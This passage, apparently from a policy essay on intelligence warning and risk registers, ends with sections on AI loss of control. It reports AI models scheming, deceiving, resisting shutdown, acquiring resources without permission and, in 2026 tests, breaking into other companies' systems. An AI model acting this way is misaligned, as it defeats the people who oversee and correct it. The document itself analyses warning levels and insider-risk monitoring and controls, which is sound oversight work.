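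The army has also decided to base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than what it thinks they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. The Rumsfeld Commission similarly emphasized what missile programs could achieve. Such a rule lowers the threshold for acting on a threat but doesn't improve anyone's ability to recognize one. Riemer, in *Learning from mistakes*, interviewed the first analysts to finish basic training after the attack and found a terrible fear of failure, which could lead to paralysis or alarmism.

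Personnel may also still be afraid to raise warnings. Soldiers and security officials said so in a report described in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026). The October Council, which produced the report, is a group of survivors and bereaved families that wants a state inquiry, so it is not a neutral source.

### Team B

A 1976 experiment pushed American intelligence in a hawkish direction. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let outside critics examine the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces while the agency's analysts prepared their annual estimate. The most controversial panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

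Team B reasonably criticized the CIA for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, but it went much further and concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win such a war. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway.

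Team B had access to the files and to the head of the CIA, two things a devil's advocate needs. But most of its members already believed that the agency was underrating the Soviet threat, and nobody set up a second panel to argue that the agency was exaggerating it. The official estimate that December was gloomier than earlier ones, although participants disagreed about how much of the change was due to Team B.

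Assigned dissent can therefore make an agency more or less hawkish. A unit that must always argue the opposite should make a hawkish agency more moderate, but a leader who chooses the dissenters can make it even more hawkish. Even the Israeli unit leans somewhat toward alarm, because one of its regular tasks is to write about sudden changes for the worse. Team B's exaggerations did little visible harm to its members' careers. Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff, Nitze became an arms negotiator, and Wolfowitz later served on the Rumsfeld Commission.

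### Assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory experiments offer some support for devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of these experiments found that people made better decisions when someone criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence was weaker for a more elaborate method, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

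Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of assigned devil's advocate in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People exposed to the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those exposed to a devil's advocate, even one they knew believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, an assigned dissenter led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

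The two findings are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. Sincere dissent works better and is more persuasive than assigned dissent, but fear of blame discourages it. Assigning someone to dissent makes it safer for them. In Lebanon, Even was assigned to dissent and also believed what he wrote, but he still failed to convince his superiors.

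Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve structured techniques that American analysts learn found that conflict between opposing views tended to improve analysis, while brainstorming face to face made people less creative. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study in which intelligence reports that used such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. A broader report is not necessarily more accurate. Like calibration training, the techniques address errors of judgment, so they would do little for an analyst who knows the right answer but is afraid to give it.

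### How a risk register works

The British government keeps a secret assessment of national risks and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, experts describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version that could still plausibly happen. They score its likelihood from 1 to 5, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. They also score its impact from 1 to 5, using measures such as deaths and economic damage. A lead department then plans for the scenario.

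In the 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, for example, the worst-case pandemic is a respiratory disease that infects half the population, puts about 1.34 million people in the hospital and kills up to 840,000. The register puts the chance of this within five years at between 5 and 25 percent, and scores it 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for impact. The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for the risk. Even a 5 percent chance of 840,000 deaths means an expected toll of 42,000.

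The top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster eight hundred times worse gets the same score. The scale is therefore a poor guide to hazards that could kill much of humanity. A very unlikely hazard of that kind would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as a very unlikely accident that killed 1,100 people.

Loss of control of AI is not one of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition. The government discusses AI in a separate analysis of "chronic" risks, which are slower, longer-lasting problems that it does not score in the same way. One reason may be that nobody can write an agreed worst-case scenario for loss of control. But officials can also avoid choosing an owner for a hazard by classing it as a slow, general trend.

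In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to assess the most serious dangers within a year and every ten years after. RAND published the first assessment for them in October 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It mentions human disempowerment as a possible result of AI, so it comes closer to covering loss of control than the British register. But it does not make a lead department responsible for each hazard, and most officials who read one edition will have left before the next.

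### Whether listing a hazard changes anything

Pandemic influenza was among the gravest risks in Britain's first public risk register in 2008 and remained there until Covid-19 arrived. The government spent money preparing for it, notably on a large stock of antiviral drugs, but it had begun buying them before it published the register. In 2016 it rehearsed its response in an exercise called Cygnus. By June 2020 officials had carried out only eight of its 22 recommendations, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

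That choice is close to what the theory predicts. Brexit had a date, and everyone would know which ministers had failed to prepare. A health secretary who serves two years has only about a 2 to 11 percent chance of facing the pandemic described in the register. But working first on the certain deadline may also have been sensible.

The official Covid inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, using a plan from 2011 that nobody had properly updated. It held responsible the health secretaries who had kept to the plan and the officials who advised them. Having a lead department evidently made blame easier to assign. But the blame came more than four years after the virus emerged, and Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, had meanwhile become chancellor.

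In the earlier model, making one official fully answerable did not lead them to act on a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening. Suppose that listing the risk in a register also brings a budget and staff, which cut the burden of acting from 0.5 to 0.1. The official will then act even if the chance of the failure being traced to them is only one in four, because the expected blame of 0.11 exceeds the burden. A register that names an owner but provides no money could therefore leave behavior unchanged and only help a later inquiry establish who was responsible.

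### Warning levels for loss of control

Two proposals from 2026 would have security agencies treat misaligned AI like dangers they already handle. The first comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which also ran the practitioner survey. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow the method intelligence agencies use to watch for an enemy attack. Analysts list the signs that would precede the event, then look for evidence of each.

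The proposal has seven such signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift away from intended behavior. All seven have already appeared in some form, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, though the review by Uuk and colleagues was more cautious about similar laboratory evidence. The proposal then sorts what observers have seen into levels:

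| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections fail and harm is large |

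The levels could change incentives by turning one distant disaster into a series of nearer events. An official may leave office long before any catastrophe, but could still have to explain ignoring a rise to level 3. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of such a rise during the official's tenure and a 60 percent chance that it would be traced to the official's inaction, and that the blame is 3 rather than 9. The expected blame is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.54, just enough to outweigh the ordinary burden of acting.

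But the break-ins of summer 2026 are hard to place on this scale. They happened during tests, which suggests level 1, but they also reached other companies' real systems and involved models from several developers, which looks more like level 3. An official who wanted to avoid acting could defend choosing level 1.

Someone also has to declare the warning level. The United States had a national intelligence officer for warning until 2011, when the director of national intelligence abolished the post, arguing that every analyst was responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell write that analysts receive little or no training in it. A new scale could have the same problem if no named officer is responsible for it. The officer would also need information from AI companies, which see most of the evidence first.

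### Misaligned AI as an insider

The second proposal would give the problem to existing offices. Agencies already run programs to catch employees who leak secrets or sabotage equipment. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that an AI model inside an agency poses the same kind of risk because it has authorized access to secret networks and could use that access to do harm. But most of the rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programs may not cover AI models.

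Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models for harmful behavior in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and keep controls that would limit the damage if testing and monitoring both failed. Agencies would also decide in advance what behavior should make a model lose its access. The existing definition of insider risk includes unintentional harm, so investigators would not have to determine whether a model intended the harm.

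An insider-risk office could counter the pressure created by the Pentagon's monthly reports on how fast it deploys AI. The office already has staff and a mission, and its officials expect to be blamed for leaks and sabotage, not for slow adoption. They would have a higher *a* and a lower *K* than the deputy in the earlier example. Treating a model as a possible traitor also sounds tough, so an official who proposes it is unlikely to look soft on a rival.

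The comparison between AI models and human insiders is imperfect. Pistillo and colleagues call the two risks functionally indistinguishable, but caution that a model may misbehave in an adversarial test and not in use. Security officers know how to check a person's debts and foreign contacts, but would need different skills to test a model. Programs for screening people have also missed insiders for decades, including the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow.

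The proposal's larger limitation is that, like the June memorandum on national security, it covers only models the government and its contractors use. It also would not help an official who wanted to propose joint limits to Beijing.
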